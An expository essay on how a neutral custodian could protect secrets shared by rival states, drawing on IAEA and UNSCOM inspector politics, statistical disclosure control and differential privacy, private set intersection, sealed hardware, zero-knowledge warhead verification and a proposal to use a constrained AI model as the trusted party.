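Secondment creates a similar problem. A government lends an employee to an international body for a few years and keeps a job open at home. Either the body or the government may pay the salary. The IAEA calls specialists whose governments cover the cost "cost-free experts". These experts give a small organisation skills it could not afford or would need only briefly. But a seconded expert's next promotion usually depends on the government, and only governments with money and specialists to spare can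 lend many people. In 1997 the UN General Assembly restricted the use of staff paid by their governments, after developing countries complained that richer ones were filling too many posts this way.

### How a state accepts or refuses an inspector

IAEA inspectors need a state's consent before they can work there. The model safeguards agreement, INFCIRC/153, sets out the designation procedure:

1. The Director General sends the state the candidate's name, qualifications, nationality and grade.
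2. The state has 30 days to accept or refuse.
3. If it accepts, the Director General may designate the candidate as an inspector for that state.
4. The state may object at any later time, and the agency must then propose somebody else.
5. If repeated refusals would impede inspections, the Director General refers the matter to the Board of Governors, which considers what action to take.

A state can reject an inspector without giving a reason. Under the Additional Protocol, it has three months to do so, and silence counts as consent. The Chemical Weapons Convention also treats silence as consent, after 30 days. Under that convention, once a state receives notice of an inspection, it can no longer remove anyone on its accepted list from the inspection team.

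A state can use its veto to keep out a real spy, since its security service may know things about a candidate that the agency does not, but it can also use it to keep out an inspector who would do the job well. The agency often can't tell why a state has refused someone, because the state may give no reason or invent one.

### Iran's withdrawals

Article 9 of Iran's safeguards agreement, reproduced in the IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement Between Iran and the Agency* (1974), follows the model. In September 2023, shortly after removing one inspector, Iran used it to withdraw its acceptance of several more at once. Grossi (2023), in *IAEA Director General's Statement on Verification in Iran*, said that Iran had removed about a third of the core group of the agency's most experienced inspectors for the country. They had "unique knowledge in enrichment technology" and had worked at Iran's enrichment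 plants. He conceded that the agreement formally permitted the withdrawal but condemned it as disproportionate and unprecedented.

"Unprecedented" describes the inspectors' expertise more accurately than their number. Iran had already refused 38 inspectors in January 2007, after the Security Council imposed sanctions on it, and the agency said then that it still had enough people.

RFE/RL cited a diplomat in Vienna as saying that Iran removed all the French and German inspectors in 2023, and that the team already had no Americans or Britons. Persian Heritage's *Iran's Exclusion of Inspectors 'Extreme, Unjustified,' UN Watchdog Says* cites another diplomatic source who put the number removed at eight.

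Iran has given two reasons for excluding inspectors. In 2023 its foreign ministry said it was retaliating for "political abuses" by the United States, France, Germany and Britain, as Agence France-Presse's *IAEA blasts Iran over latest inspector exclusion* (2023) reported. Earlier that week the four governments had threatened Iran with action at the IAEA's Board. In June 2025, in a note that the IAEA circulated, Iran added that nobody could reasonably expect it to fully trust inspectors from states that had acted against it at the Board.

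Any rival might give the second reason, and it has some basis in how governments have treated international staff. But the timing fits the first reason better. These inspectors had worked in Iran for some time, and Iran removed them within days of a diplomatic quarrel, without publicly accusing any of them of misconduct. If a state excludes people to punish their governments, it is treating them as those governments' agents, which Article VII is meant to prevent.

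Iran also argued that the agency had hardly suffered. By Iran's count, the agency's Iran office had 125 inspectors at the end of 2024, and the agency carried out 493 inspections in Iran that year. Both sides' figures could be correct. Eight people are about 6% of 125, but they could also be a third of a core group of 24. An office can have enough people to count cylinders but too few who would notice unusual piping in a cascade of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Such knowledge is most common in countries that enrich uranium, such as France and Germany.

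The formal remedy for repeated refusals did little. In November 2023 Grossi called the exclusions a "very serious blow", according to Reuters' *Iran's barring of inspectors is serious blow to IAEA's work, Grossi says* (2023). But the Board took no action at its meeting that month, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Condemns Iran for Failure to Cooperate*. In June 2024 the Board called on Iran to reverse the withdrawals. Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, replied that month that Iran's position "will remain as it is".

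When Grossi visited Tehran in November 2024, Iran provisionally agreed to consider four other experienced inspectors. A week later the Board passed another resolution criticizing Iran. The agency proposed the four on 12 December, and four days later Iran rejected them in a letter that, according to the IAEA, cited what had happened around the Board meeting. The letter did not cite the candidates themselves, so Iran was evidently using the inspectors as a bargaining chip.

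In August 2025 Iran withdrew its approval of two more inspectors over the pages they had taken from Fordow. Unlike its earlier objections, this one concerned something the inspectors had done. Which inspectors Iran accepts now matters less, because it has let none into the bombed sites since June 2025, as Murphy reported.

### Spies among the inspectors in Iraq

Iranian officials have accused IAEA inspectors of spying but have not published proof. A similar accusation in Iraq in the 1990s turned out to be partly true.

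After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles. The IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme. Governments lent UNSCOM most of its experts and usually kept paying them.

UNSCOM had little choice but to rely on people from weapons programmes, because few others knew how to recognise one. Richard Spertzel, who led its biological inspections, had worked in the American biological weapons programme before President Nixon ended it in 1969. In 1995 inspectors used this expertise to confront Iraq over importing far more growth medium, a food for bacteria, than its hospitals could have used. That July Iraq admitted for the first time that it had produced biological warfare agents.

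UNSCOM also depended on foreign intelligence. An American U-2 aircraft took photographs for it, with Iraq's knowledge. From the mid-1990s, inspectors secretly listened to the radio traffic of Iraqi security units to learn how they moved hidden material. Scott Ritter, a former US Marine intelligence officer who organised much of this work, described it in his book *Endgame* (1999). In January 1999, American officials acknowledged to reporters that the United States had helped with the eavesdropping.

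UNSCOM's job was to look for hidden weapons. But some of the units that hid material also guarded Saddam Hussein, so recordings made in that search would also have been useful to anyone who wanted to overthrow or kill him. Ritter complained that by 1998 the United States controlled the operation and gave UNSCOM little of what it collected.

A more serious charge came in March 1999, when Barton Gellman, citing anonymous officials, reported in the *Washington Post* that American intelligence had hidden listening equipment in the system that relayed pictures from UNSCOM's monitoring cameras. The officials said that the equipment intercepted Iraqi military communications, which had nothing to do with the inspections, and that UNSCOM's leaders did not know about it.

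Rolf Ekéus, a Swedish diplomat who led UNSCOM until 1997, gave some support to the general accusation in 2002. He told Swedish radio that the United States and other countries had pressed for inspections that would serve their own purposes and had wanted to know where Saddam was. Ekéus was in a position to know, though he was speaking five years after leaving.

Some critics also believe that the United States used information from UNSCOM to choose targets when it and Britain bombed Iraq in December 1998, but this remains unproven. The targets included security and Republican Guard buildings of the kind that inspectors had studied, but American intelligence had other ways to find them. Iraq's claim that the whole mission was a cover for spying is wrong, because UNSCOM supervised the destruction of tens of thousands of chemical munitions.

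UNSCOM left Iraq just before the bombing and never went back. The revelations made it much harder for UNSCOM's supporters on the Security Council to argue for its return, though they can't have caused the break with Iraq, since most of them came afterwards and Iraq had obstructed inspectors for years. Inspectors did not work in Iraq again for almost four years.

### A successor with its own staff

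In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), led by Hans Blix, a Swedish former head of the IAEA. The resolution required UNMOVIC's staff to be international civil servants under Article 100 of the UN Charter, drawn from the widest possible range of countries. UNMOVIC employed its inspectors directly and paid them from Iraqi oil revenue that the UN controlled, so governments no longer paid their salaries.

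Blix still accepted intelligence from governments, but he insisted that it flow only one way. UNMOVIC could use a tip to choose a site, but it would not tell the government what it found there in return. Very few UNMOVIC staff saw the tips. Governments may give less under a one-way rule, because intelligence services are used to trading information.

Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002. In February 2003 Blix told the Security Council that they had made more than 400 inspections without notice and had seen no convincing evidence that Iraq knew in advance where they were going. This suggests UNMOVIC kept its plans secret. A leak would have let Iraq clear a site before inspectors arrived. The episode is weaker evidence that independent staff win a suspicious state's cooperation, because Iraq readmitted the inspectors while the United States was preparing to invade.

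Some former UNSCOM inspectors complained that UNMOVIC had given up too much experience in making the change. UNMOVIC trained new recruits, but a course can't fully replace years of questioning the same Iraqi officials.

### Removing the person at the top

A state that cannot choose a custodian's staff may try to replace their director. José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, became the first head of the OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate, in 1997. Member states unanimously reappointed him in 2000 for a second term, due to run until 2005.

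In early 2002 the United States demanded that Bustani leave, accusing him of mismanagement and of taking initiatives without consulting members. He refused, and an American motion of no confidence in him failed in the executive council. The United States then called a special conference of the member states, which dismissed him on 22 April by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. The United States paid more than a fifth of the OPCW's budget, and its unhappiness threatened the organisation's finances.

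Bustani believes the real reason was his effort to persuade Iraq to join the Chemical Weapons Convention, which would have opened the country to his inspectors and weakened one argument for war. John Bolton, the American official who led the campaign, said the problem was Bustani's competence. The timing makes Bustani's account plausible but doesn't prove it, and the OPCW did have budget problems. Some states may have voted against him simply to keep the organisation running.

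Bustani took his case to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes from many international bodies. In July 2003 it ruled the dismissal unlawful. The judges reasoned that a fixed term protects the independence of an organisation's head, because officials would be "vulnerable to pressures and to political change" if members could end the term whenever they liked. They accepted that grave misconduct might justify dismissal, but only after a fair procedure, which Bustani had not had.

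The tribunal awarded him his pay for the rest of the term and 50,000 euros in damages, but it did not return him to office, where a successor had been working for a year. The OPCW had to pay the award, rather than the government that had campaigned against him. A custodian's founders could offer stronger protection by allowing a vote to dismiss the head only after an independent panel has found misconduct.

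### The best readers work for the rivals

The people best able to assess secret information often come from the states that want to learn it or hide it. UNSCOM needed veterans of weapons programmes, and the IAEA needs people who understand enrichment plants. A custodian can mix the rivals' experts, exclude them, or limit what they see.

Since 1991 a joint agency of Argentina and Brazil, which once had competing nuclear programmes, has sent Argentine inspectors to Brazilian plants and Brazilian inspectors to Argentine ones. The inspectors come from the two countries' nuclear organisations, so they know the technology, and each government has a reason to treat the other's inspectors well. The IAEA also inspects both countries, which makes it harder for them to conceal something together. But the two governments had begun to trust each other before they set up the agency, and each showed the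 other roughly as much as it saw.

Mixed teams work badly when only one side has a secret to protect. If the custodian gave A's whole file on the tampered electricity model to two engineers, one from each state, B's engineer would learn about the port, the testing tool and the informant. This would have the same effect as A sending the file to B.

Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, by contrast, if one state accuses another of a secret test, no citizen of either may join the inspection team. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, although it doesn't exclude citizens of the two states' allies. The rule works only if enough specialists are citizens of other countries, which is doubtful in a field that two countries dominate.

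Who decides on the exclusion also matters. When Iraq ordered UNSCOM's American inspectors to leave in the autumn of 1997, UNSCOM withdrew nearly all the others too, to protect the principle that an inspected state may not choose its inspectors by nationality. The Americans returned within weeks. A rule that excludes both rivals' nationals from the start weakens this principle less, because neither rival can use exclusion as a punishment later.

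A custodian can use more people if each of them sees less. At Brazil's enrichment plant at Resende, panels hide parts of the centrifuges from IAEA inspectors, who instead check the uranium that goes in and comes out. This protects the design, but it works only if the inspectors can answer their question without seeing it.

Restrictions based on nationality can cause resentment. In December 2002 Iraq gave the Security Council a declaration of about 12,000 pages on its weapons programmes. The five permanent members, all nuclear powers, received complete copies. The ten elected members got an edited version, because the original contained information that could help someone build a weapon, and they had to trust the permanent members about what was missing. The precaution was sensible, but Syria, one of the ten, objected to the unequal treatment.

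The safest arrangement for A's file is probably to have engineers from third states read all of it, while the custodian puts narrow questions to specialists from B, such as which version of the model their grid uses, without explaining why. A and B could each refuse individual readers when the custodian proposed them, but neither could remove anyone while a case was open. They would have to agree on the list in advance, because a state with 30 days to consider a name might not answer until long after the next blackout.

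## What do published totals reveal about the parties behind them?

A custodian can disclose secrets through the statistics it publishes, even if its staff never leak anything. Suppose states A and B report their AI incidents to a custodian that publishes only the total, which is nine for the year. If A reported four, it can subtract them from the total to learn that B reported five. B can work out A's figure in the same way.

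Statisticians use the term "differencing" for finding a hidden figure by subtracting known figures from a published total. With more than two parties, this requires some of them to share their figures. If five states report a total of 23 incidents and four of them find that together they reported 17, they know the fifth reported six. If only three share their figures, they learn just the sum of the other two. So a state joining a custodian should ask how many of the other members would share their figures with each other, which matters more than the total number of members.

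### How meat companies identified their rivals

Published averages can reveal as much about the parties behind them as published totals. Agri Stats, an Indiana company, collected data from competing American producers of chicken, pork and turkey and sold them reports comparing their costs, output and prices. The US government and several states sued it, alleging that the reports helped the producers raise prices. The complaint and the settlement proposed in May 2026 appear in the Federal Register's *United States et al. v. Agri Stats, Inc* (2026).

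For each product, a producer could see its own sales and price next to the industry's total sales and average price. Sometimes only two producers sold a product, so each could work out the other's figures. Suppose one sold 20 of the 100 tonnes sold, at $1,000 a tonne, and the average price was $1,200. Total revenue was $120,000, of which that producer earned $20,000. Its rival therefore earned $100,000 from 80 tonnes, or $1,250 a tonne.

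Other reports gave figures for individual plants under code numbers. A Tyson manager testified that once he had recognised a plant in one report, he could find it in others, because the figures often had four decimal places. An employee of Butterball, a turkey producer, boasted of identifying the companies in one ranking "with 100% certainty".

Agri Stats argued that its reports did not disclose actual prices or production volumes, according to WilmerHale's *DOJ, States Reach Significant Settlement in Agri Stats Information Sharing Antitrust Litigation* (2026). The parties settled before trial, so no court ruled on the allegations, but the testimony and internal messages make it fairly clear that producers could identify each other. It is less clear that any of them minded, since at least one subscriber said it would drop certain reports if Agri Stats stopped listing the participants. The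 case is good evidence of what insiders can infer from anonymous figures, but not of how a custodian behaves when the companies that give it data want to stay anonymous.

### The usual defences

Statistical offices often hide a table entry that rests on only a few cases. A custodian might publish this table of AI incidents:

| Sector | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Ports | hidden |
| Hospitals | 6 |
| Power stations | 4 |
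| Total | 11 |

Anyone can subtract ten from eleven and find the single incident at a port. The custodian therefore has to hide a second, harmless figure, which Statistics Netherlands' *Statistical Disclosure Control* calls complementary suppression. If it hides the hospital figure, most readers learn only that hospitals and ports had a total of seven incidents. But a health ministry that knows about all six hospital incidents can still work out the figure for ports. Hiding small figures also does not protect parties whose data make up a larger one, as *Privacy and Bias Analysis of Disclosure Avoidance Systems* (2023) points out. The total of nine for A and B exposed both parties even though it was not small.

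A can still infer a range from a rounded total. If the custodian rounds nine to the nearest five and publishes ten, A knows that the true total is between eight and twelve. A reported four of these, so B reported between four and eight. If the custodian updates the total often, A can narrow the range by submitting invented minor incidents one at a time until the published figure changes. If the figure is still ten after three invented incidents but fifteen after the fourth, the true total has just reached thirteen, so it was nine when A started, provided B submitted nothing in the meantime. The custodian can make this much harder by checking reports before counting them, or by publishing only once a year.

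Broad categories hide which party had an incident if several parties could plausibly have had it. "Transport" is safer than "ports" for an incident at a port, unless only one member uses AI in its transport system. Changing the categories can also undo the protection. If the custodian first publishes twelve incidents for energy and transport together, and later reports that eleven of them were in energy, readers can work out that one was in transport.

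A custodian can also delay publication. Under the proposed Agri Stats settlement, data must be at least 45 days old on average, and the company must wait at least 90 days before reporting figures that reflect production decisions. Delay suits prices because they go out of date. But the government concedes in its explanation of the settlement that figures several months old may still be current if companies renew their contracts only once or twice a year. Delay helps much less when the secret is that an incident happened at all, because that fact doesn't go out of date.

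A custodian can also refuse to publish totals that come mostly from one contributor. For reports that cover at least half the market, the settlement requires data from at least three producers, with none supplying more than 70%. Suppose three firms contribute 65, 30 and 5 to a total of 100, which satisfies both conditions. The second firm can subtract its own 30 and get 70, which is within 8% of the largest firm's 65. Linehan and Dineen, in *CSO Best Practice for Statistical Disclosure Control of Tabular Data*, guidance for Ireland's statistics office, list a stricter "p% rule", which blocks a total if one contributor could estimate another's figure to within a set percentage. If that percentage were 10%, the rule would block this total. But a small contributor can guess from a refusal to publish that another firm supplied most of the total.

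### Adding noise

These defences fail when a reader knows something the custodian did not expect. Differential privacy, which dates from 2006, adds random noise to the results to limit what a reader can learn about a protected item, whatever else the reader knows. Near and Darais (2023), in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, write that it promises a result that will be about the same whether or not you contribute your data.

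The formal definition compares two sets of reports, *D* and *D′*, that differ by one protected item, such as a single incident. A random procedure *M* turns either set into a published figure. *M* is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible results,

Pr[*M*(*D*) is in *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) is in *S*].

A smaller ε gives stronger protection. At ε = 0.5, e^ε is about 1.65, so no result is more than 1.65 times as likely with the incident as without it. If A thought there was a 50% chance that B had suffered a particular incident, the published figure could raise A's estimate to at most 62%.

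The Laplace mechanism is a standard way to achieve this for a count. The custodian adds a random number from the Laplace distribution, which peaks at zero and falls away equally on both sides. Lecture notes from the University of Washington give the scale of the noise, *b*, as Δ/ε, where the sensitivity, Δ, is the most that one protected item can change the true count.

This works because the probability of noise of size *x* is proportional to e^(−|*x*|/*b*). Adding or removing one protected item moves the true count by at most Δ, which changes the probability of any published figure by a factor of at most e^(Δ/*b*). This factor equals e^ε because *b* = Δ/ε. The noise has a variance of 2*b*², according to Boston University's *Introduction to Differential Privacy*, so its standard deviation is about 1.41*b*.

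The amount of noise depends heavily on what the custodian is trying to hide:

| Protected item | Sensitivity | Noise scale at ε = 0.5 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One incident | 1 | 2 | about 2.8 |
| A state's whole count, up to 20 | 20 | 40 | about 57 |

With the smaller noise, A can subtract its own four incidents from the published total and estimate that B had about five, give or take three. A can tell that B probably had several incidents, but not whether B had a particular one. *Differential Privacy* (Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani, 2024) discusses this as "group privacy". For a group of five incidents, the effective ε is five times as large, or 2.5, and the factor of 1.65 grows to about 12.

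The larger noise protects B's whole count but makes the total too inaccurate to be useful. The published figure would be wrong by more than nine about 80% of the time, and it could easily be negative. The custodian could replace negative figures with zero without weakening the protection, though this would make its totals too high on average.

Some statisticians prefer noise that can't exceed a fixed limit. Bach (2020), in *Differential privacy and noisy confidentiality concepts for European population statistics*, argues that unlimited noise could damage important features of a census without a clear need, and that limited noise can control the risk well enough. This is reasonable for a census, where most counts are large, but when incidents are rare, a limit can reveal that one occurred. If the noise never exceeds two and the custodian publishes a total of three, there must have been at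 least one incident.

### Publishing again and again

Each new release about the same incidents weakens the protection, because the values of ε add up. If the custodian publishes the same yearly total every month, with fresh noise at ε = 0.5 each time, the combined ε after twelve months is 6, and e^6 is about 400. A reader can average the twelve figures, which reduces the standard deviation of the noise from 2.8 to 0.8 and usually gives an estimate within one incident of the true total.

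To keep the combined ε at 0.5, the custodian would have to divide it among the twelve releases, which would raise the standard deviation of each from 2.8 to about 34. Drawing the noise once and repeating the same figure requires much less noise. The custodian can also publish only new incidents each month instead of a running total, so that each incident counts once. This protects single incidents but not a state's whole record, which accumulates over many months. Late reports and corrections also cause problems because each revision is another release about a period the custodian has already covered.

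Noise in the statistics also does nothing to protect the original reports, which a hacker could still steal from the custodian's computers.

### What can an outsider learn from the trafficking database?

The IAEA publishes yearly totals from its trafficking database, apparently without adding noise. The running total was 4,243 in the edition that NEI Magazine reported, 4,390 in the IAEA's next release and 4,626 in the one after that, according to Nuclear News. The differences, 147 and 236, exactly match the numbers the agency announced for 2024 and 2025. The yearly figure therefore seems to count reports added to the database that year, even if the incidents happened much earlier.

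A reader who missed this could conclude that lost and stolen radioactive material became 60% more common in a year. The agency attributed the increase to retrospective reporting, and the totals weakly support that explanation. States reported 168 incidents in 2023, so the average for 2023 to 2025 is 184, close to the usual level of about 180, but some of the late reports may concern incidents from long before 2023. The public totals don't show how many of the 236 incidents took place in 2025.

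The totals also don't show who sent the late reports. The number of reporting states rose from 32 to 34 while the number of reports rose by 89. The extra reports could have come from two new states, from more than two if some of the previous 32 didn't report again, or from a regular contributor clearing an old backlog.

The figures for trafficking are just as easy to misread. Incidents with a probable link to trafficking or malicious use fell from six in 2023 to three in 2024, but incidents of unclear intent rose from ten to 21. Smuggling may have declined, or states may have known less about what they found. When a state later corrects a report by moving a theft from one group to another, the running totals for both groups change without any new incident. Physics Today reported that even the long-term trends appear to reflect better detection and reporting practices.

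An outsider could learn more if the agency broke down its totals by the year of the incident. If the count for 2006 rose by one between two editions, a journalist might connect the late report with a court case or public inquiry that had just finished. Governments can also weaken each other's protection by publishing their own figures, as Britain did when it released a list of its eight incidents. If 33 of the 34 reporting states published their figures for 2025, anyone could subtract them from the total to find the remaining state's figure.

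What published totals reveal matters less for the database than it would for a custodian that shares only totals, because the other participating states already receive at least a basic version of each report. Publishing only totals mainly keeps details from the public and from states outside the scheme.

### Few parties and rare events

The same amount of noise distorts a large total proportionally less than a small one. At ε = 0.5, hiding any one state's count of up to 20 takes noise with a standard deviation of 57, whether the custodian has two members or 145. That is about a quarter of the 236 incidents reported in 2025, but more than six times A and B's total of nine. Even the database would lose useful detail. If the IAEA had added independent noise of this size to both years' totals, the rise of 89 reports would have been only slightly larger than the standard deviation of the difference,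 80.

Having many contributors also protects against differencing. If only two states contribute to a total, each can subtract its own figure to get the other's. With more states, all the others usually have to pool their figures to calculate one state's exactly, which is hard to arrange among 145 governments.

Rare events pose a further difficulty because readers often want the same information the depositor wants to hide. If a custodian's total for attacks on power stations rises from zero to one, the warning is the news of that one attack. Adding enough noise to conceal the attack also conceals the warning, and using broader categories makes the warning too vague to act on.

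A custodian serving two rivals would probably do better to send specific warnings than to publish totals. Either rival could subtract its own figure from a total to find the other's, but a depositor can check the wording of a warning before it goes out.

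## Can cryptography or sealed hardware replace a human custodian?

A custodian's staff can leak a secret or surrender it to a court because they hold it in readable form. Several technologies can already do parts of a custodian's work by letting rivals compare, seal or test information without anyone else reading it.

### Comparing incidents without showing them

Suppose states A and B have each recorded an AI incident and want to know whether the two incidents are the same. Neither wants to describe its incident unless the other already knows about it. They could both describe their incidents to a custodian, who would answer yes or no. Secure multiparty computation, a cryptographic technique, gives them that answer without a custodian. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) describes it as a joint computation on private inputs that reveals only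 the output.

A and B could try to compare incidents without a custodian by exchanging hashes. A hash function turns any text into a short string of characters, called a hash, that acts as its fingerprint. The same text always produces the same hash, and nobody can practically run a good hash function backwards to recover the text. If the two hashes match, A and B have recorded the same incident.

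Comparing plain hashes fails if B can guess what A might have written. Suppose each entry consists of a date in the past year, one of 50 sectors and one of 200 AI models. There are only 365 × 50 × 200 = 3.65 million possible entries. A laptop can hash them all within seconds, so B can find the one that produces A's hash. Adding a secret word to every entry doesn't help, because B must know the word too or its hashes would never match A's. Plain hashes are safe only when the entry is unguessable, for example because it includes a long random string that the attackers used.

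Private set intersection, a kind of secure multiparty computation, solves the guessing problem. In one version, each state has a secret exponent, say 3 for A and 5 for B. They work modulo 23, dividing every result by 23 and keeping the remainder. A public rule turns each incident into a number, and A's incident becomes 3.

1. A raises 3 to the power 3, which gives 27, and sends B the remainder, 4.
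2. B raises 4 to the power 5, which gives 1,024. The remainder is 12.
3. If B has recorded the same incident, B also starts from 3. It raises 3 to the power 5, which gives 243, and sends A the remainder, 13.
4. A raises 13 to the power 3, which gives 2,197. The remainder is again 12.
5. A and B compare their final numbers. Both are 12, so the incidents match.

If B has recorded a different incident, which the rule turns into 2, B sends A the number 9, and A turns it into 16. Since 16 is not 12, both states learn that their incidents differ.

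The method works because applying the exponents in either order raises the starting number to the power 15. B can't test its guesses against the 4 it received, because it would need A's exponent to work out what each guess would become. With numbers this small, B could find the exponent by trying them all. Real systems make that search impractical by using numbers hundreds of digits long, or an equivalent based on curves. A rival could still store the messages in case someone breaks the mathematics later, a reasonable worry after the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026.

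B can also cheat without breaking the cryptography. If the states compare whole lists, B could enter all 3.65 million possible incidents and learn A's entire list from the matches. A can limit how many entries B submits, but B needs only one to check for a particular incident. Whichever state learns the result first can also quit before the other learns it.

Private set intersection normally finds only exact matches. If A writes "port blackout, 3 May" and B writes "grid failure, 4 May" about the same event, it will not match the two entries. Related methods tolerate differences in spelling or format, but Duddu and He point out that they don't match descriptions that are similar only in meaning. Rivals would do better to compare something exact, such as the hash of a tampered file.

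Secure multiparty computation can answer more complicated questions if the parties can write each one as a circuit, a network of simple logical steps. Larger circuits take longer to run. Duddu and He cite a system that takes about five minutes to produce each token (a word or part of one) from a small language model. At that speed, a 300-token warning would take about a day.

### Sealing a record until later

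Hashes can also replace some uses of a custodian's safe. When A discovers the tampered electricity model, it can add a long random number to its file, hash the two together and give B the hash, which cryptographers call a commitment. B can't guess the contents, because it would have to guess the random number too. If B later blames A for a blackout, A can reveal the file and the number, and B can hash them itself to check that A wrote the file before the accusation.

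A could cheat by making several commitments on the same day, each naming a different culprit, and later opening the most convenient one. B can guard against this by counting A's commitments and asking to see the others.

Perry and Zhukov (2025), in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, propose a system of this kind for arms control. Each state would make a commitment for every warhead and add another whenever the warhead's record changed, such as after a move. The other state could ask to open selected entries. The owner would supply zero-knowledge proofs for the rest, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Such a proof could show that a warhead had gone to a permitted site without naming the site. The system combines American and Russian hash functions, so neither state has to rely entirely on the other's.

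The facts would still come from each state's own database. Perry and Zhukov argue that states keep these databases accurate because an error could mean losing track of a bomb. That is plausible for warheads but less reassuring for AI incidents, since a government could omit an embarrassing one from its records with little danger to itself.

### Sealing the computer

Trusted hardware is a protected area of a processor, designed to hide data even from the machine's owner and to prove which program it is running. Two rivals could agree on a program, send it their encrypted files and receive only the answer. In benchmarks that Duddu and He cite, AI models run less than 7% slower on trusted hardware, so it is far more practical for large tasks than secure multiparty computation.

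Sealed hardware protects data mainly by isolating it, so that other software on the machine can't read or change it, and by encrypting what the processor stores in memory. Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail* explains that manufacturers intend this to work even if an attacker controls all the system's software.

Attestation lets A and B check remotely which program the processor is running. The processor hashes the program, adds a random number that A or B has just chosen, and signs both with a secret key. The random number shows that the signed report is not a copy of an old one. A and B then check the signature against the manufacturer's records and the hash against the program they agreed on.

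A and B still have to trust the manufacturer, which certifies the keys. The best-known suppliers, Intel, AMD and Nvidia, are all American, so a Chinese ministry would be relying on companies that must obey American law. Both states also need to examine the program carefully beforehand, because attestation can prove that the agreed program is running but not that it is free of flaws.

In 2025 researchers published attacks that defeated leading sealed-hardware designs. The attackers needed physical access to the machine to place a device between the processor and its memory. SecurityWeek reported that one attack could extract secret keys from Intel and AMD systems and compromise Nvidia's protection for AI programs. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) reports that an attacker with the right key can also forge attestation reports. A could therefore receive a valid signature for an unprotected program.

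The manufacturers don't claim to prevent this. Intel repeated in its security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) that such physical attacks were outside the scope of its protection. A thorough repair would require changes to the processor itself, and Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for one.

Researchers who developed one of the attacks told SecurityWeek that the most likely attackers for a cloud customer include rogue employees, technicians and the police. If B holds the machine, B's intelligence service can work on it for months without having to break in anywhere. A should put on that machine only what it would be willing to send B directly.

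Sakurai's remedy is for the organisation that guards a machine to certify that machine's processor. Users can then check that they are connected to a machine in the organisation's building rather than one in an attacker's laboratory. The check takes a few milliseconds, but it is worthless if the organisation guards the machine badly. Rivals who used it would still need a neutral body with a secure building and reliable guards. The guards would not have to read any files, which would make casual leaks much less likely, but a court could still order them to hand over the machine.

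### Checking a warhead without seeing it

Inspectors have a similar problem when a state wants to prove that an object is a nuclear warhead without revealing its design. *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) proposes a way to compare the object with a genuine warhead without ever recording its shape.

1. The inspectors pick a reference warhead that they have reason to trust, such as one from a deployed missile. The host state presents another object and says it is identical.
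2. In private, the host prepares a set of detectors for each object. Neutrons leave countable bubbles in these detectors. Suppose the neutron beam makes 1,000 bubbles in a detector with nothing in the way, but only 300 behind a certain part of a real warhead. The host loads the detector for that part with 700 bubbles in advance.
3. The inspectors choose at random which set of detectors goes with which object.
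4. The host turns on the beam. Behind a real warhead, every detector ends up with about 1,000 bubbles, as if nothing had been there. The inspectors learn that the objects match but see no outline of either.

A fake that let through enough neutrons for 500 bubbles would produce a total of 1,200. The host could hide this by loading 500 bubbles instead of 700, but the inspectors might put those detectors behind the reference warhead. With one real warhead and one fake, the host would escape detection about half the time. After ten rounds with fresh detectors and new random choices, its chance of escaping detection every time would be about one in a thousand.

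The 2014 results were calculations. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) reports the first physical test, which used steel and aluminium cubes in place of warheads. An identical arrangement gave the expected flat result of about 1,200 bubbles. The test clearly exposed three altered arrangements. A fourth, in which one aluminium cube replaced a steel one, was borderline and would have needed more testing.

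Other groups have since tried different ways to hide the measurement. In *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019), Engel and Danagoulian put a filter of secret composition in the beam, so that inspectors could measure only the object and the filter together. In *Demonstration and Concept of Operations for a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Passive Imaging Measurement* (2025), Sweany, Marleau and colleagues ran twenty laboratory trials of an imaging system and concluded that its alarm rates were high enough to encourage states to comply.

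The measuring equipment could contain a hidden recorder. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) addresses this risk with a counter built from about 500 simple electrical parts, each large enough to X-ray or take apart. Only 15 of them carry the sensitive signal. The device reliably distinguished highly enriched uranium from depleted uranium, but the team has not yet tested it on plutonium or on fakes with a different shape.

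Kowitt and colleagues also suggest that inspectors supply several copies of the equipment and let the host take apart all but two. If two of ten copies were rigged, both would escape this check only one time in 45. But a single rigged copy would escape one time in five, so the host would want many more copies.

Experts at Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, found a more basic limitation in the 2014 proposal. The method shows that objects match, but inspectors need some other reason to believe that the reference is a warhead. Otherwise, every object could be an identical empty container (Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, 2015, *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise*). A failed test can also expose secrets. If the host slightly misaligns a genuine warhead, the bubbles no longer cancel out and part of the warhead's outline appears (Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues,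 *Zero Knowledge Protocol*).

Governments have not yet used any of these methods under a treaty. Kowitt and colleagues note that no state has even tried to verify warhead dismantlement under an agreement with another state.

### An AI model as the trusted party

All these methods need a precise question, such as whether two numbers or objects match. A custodian often has to answer vaguer ones, such as which parts of A's file would help B's engineers. In *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025) propose giving such questions to an AI model that operates under strict limits.

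The parties would agree in advance on the model, its instructions, what they may feed into it and what may come out. For example, a regulator might want to know whether a company stores passwords unsafely. The model would read the company's code and database, but the system would let it output only "YES" or "NO". The proposal rests on three assumptions:

- The model keeps no memory of what it reads, so one user's secrets can't appear in an answer to the next.
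- Fixed rules control what information enters and leaves, and the parties can check that the system follows them.
- The model is good enough at the task, and the parties have reason to trust it.

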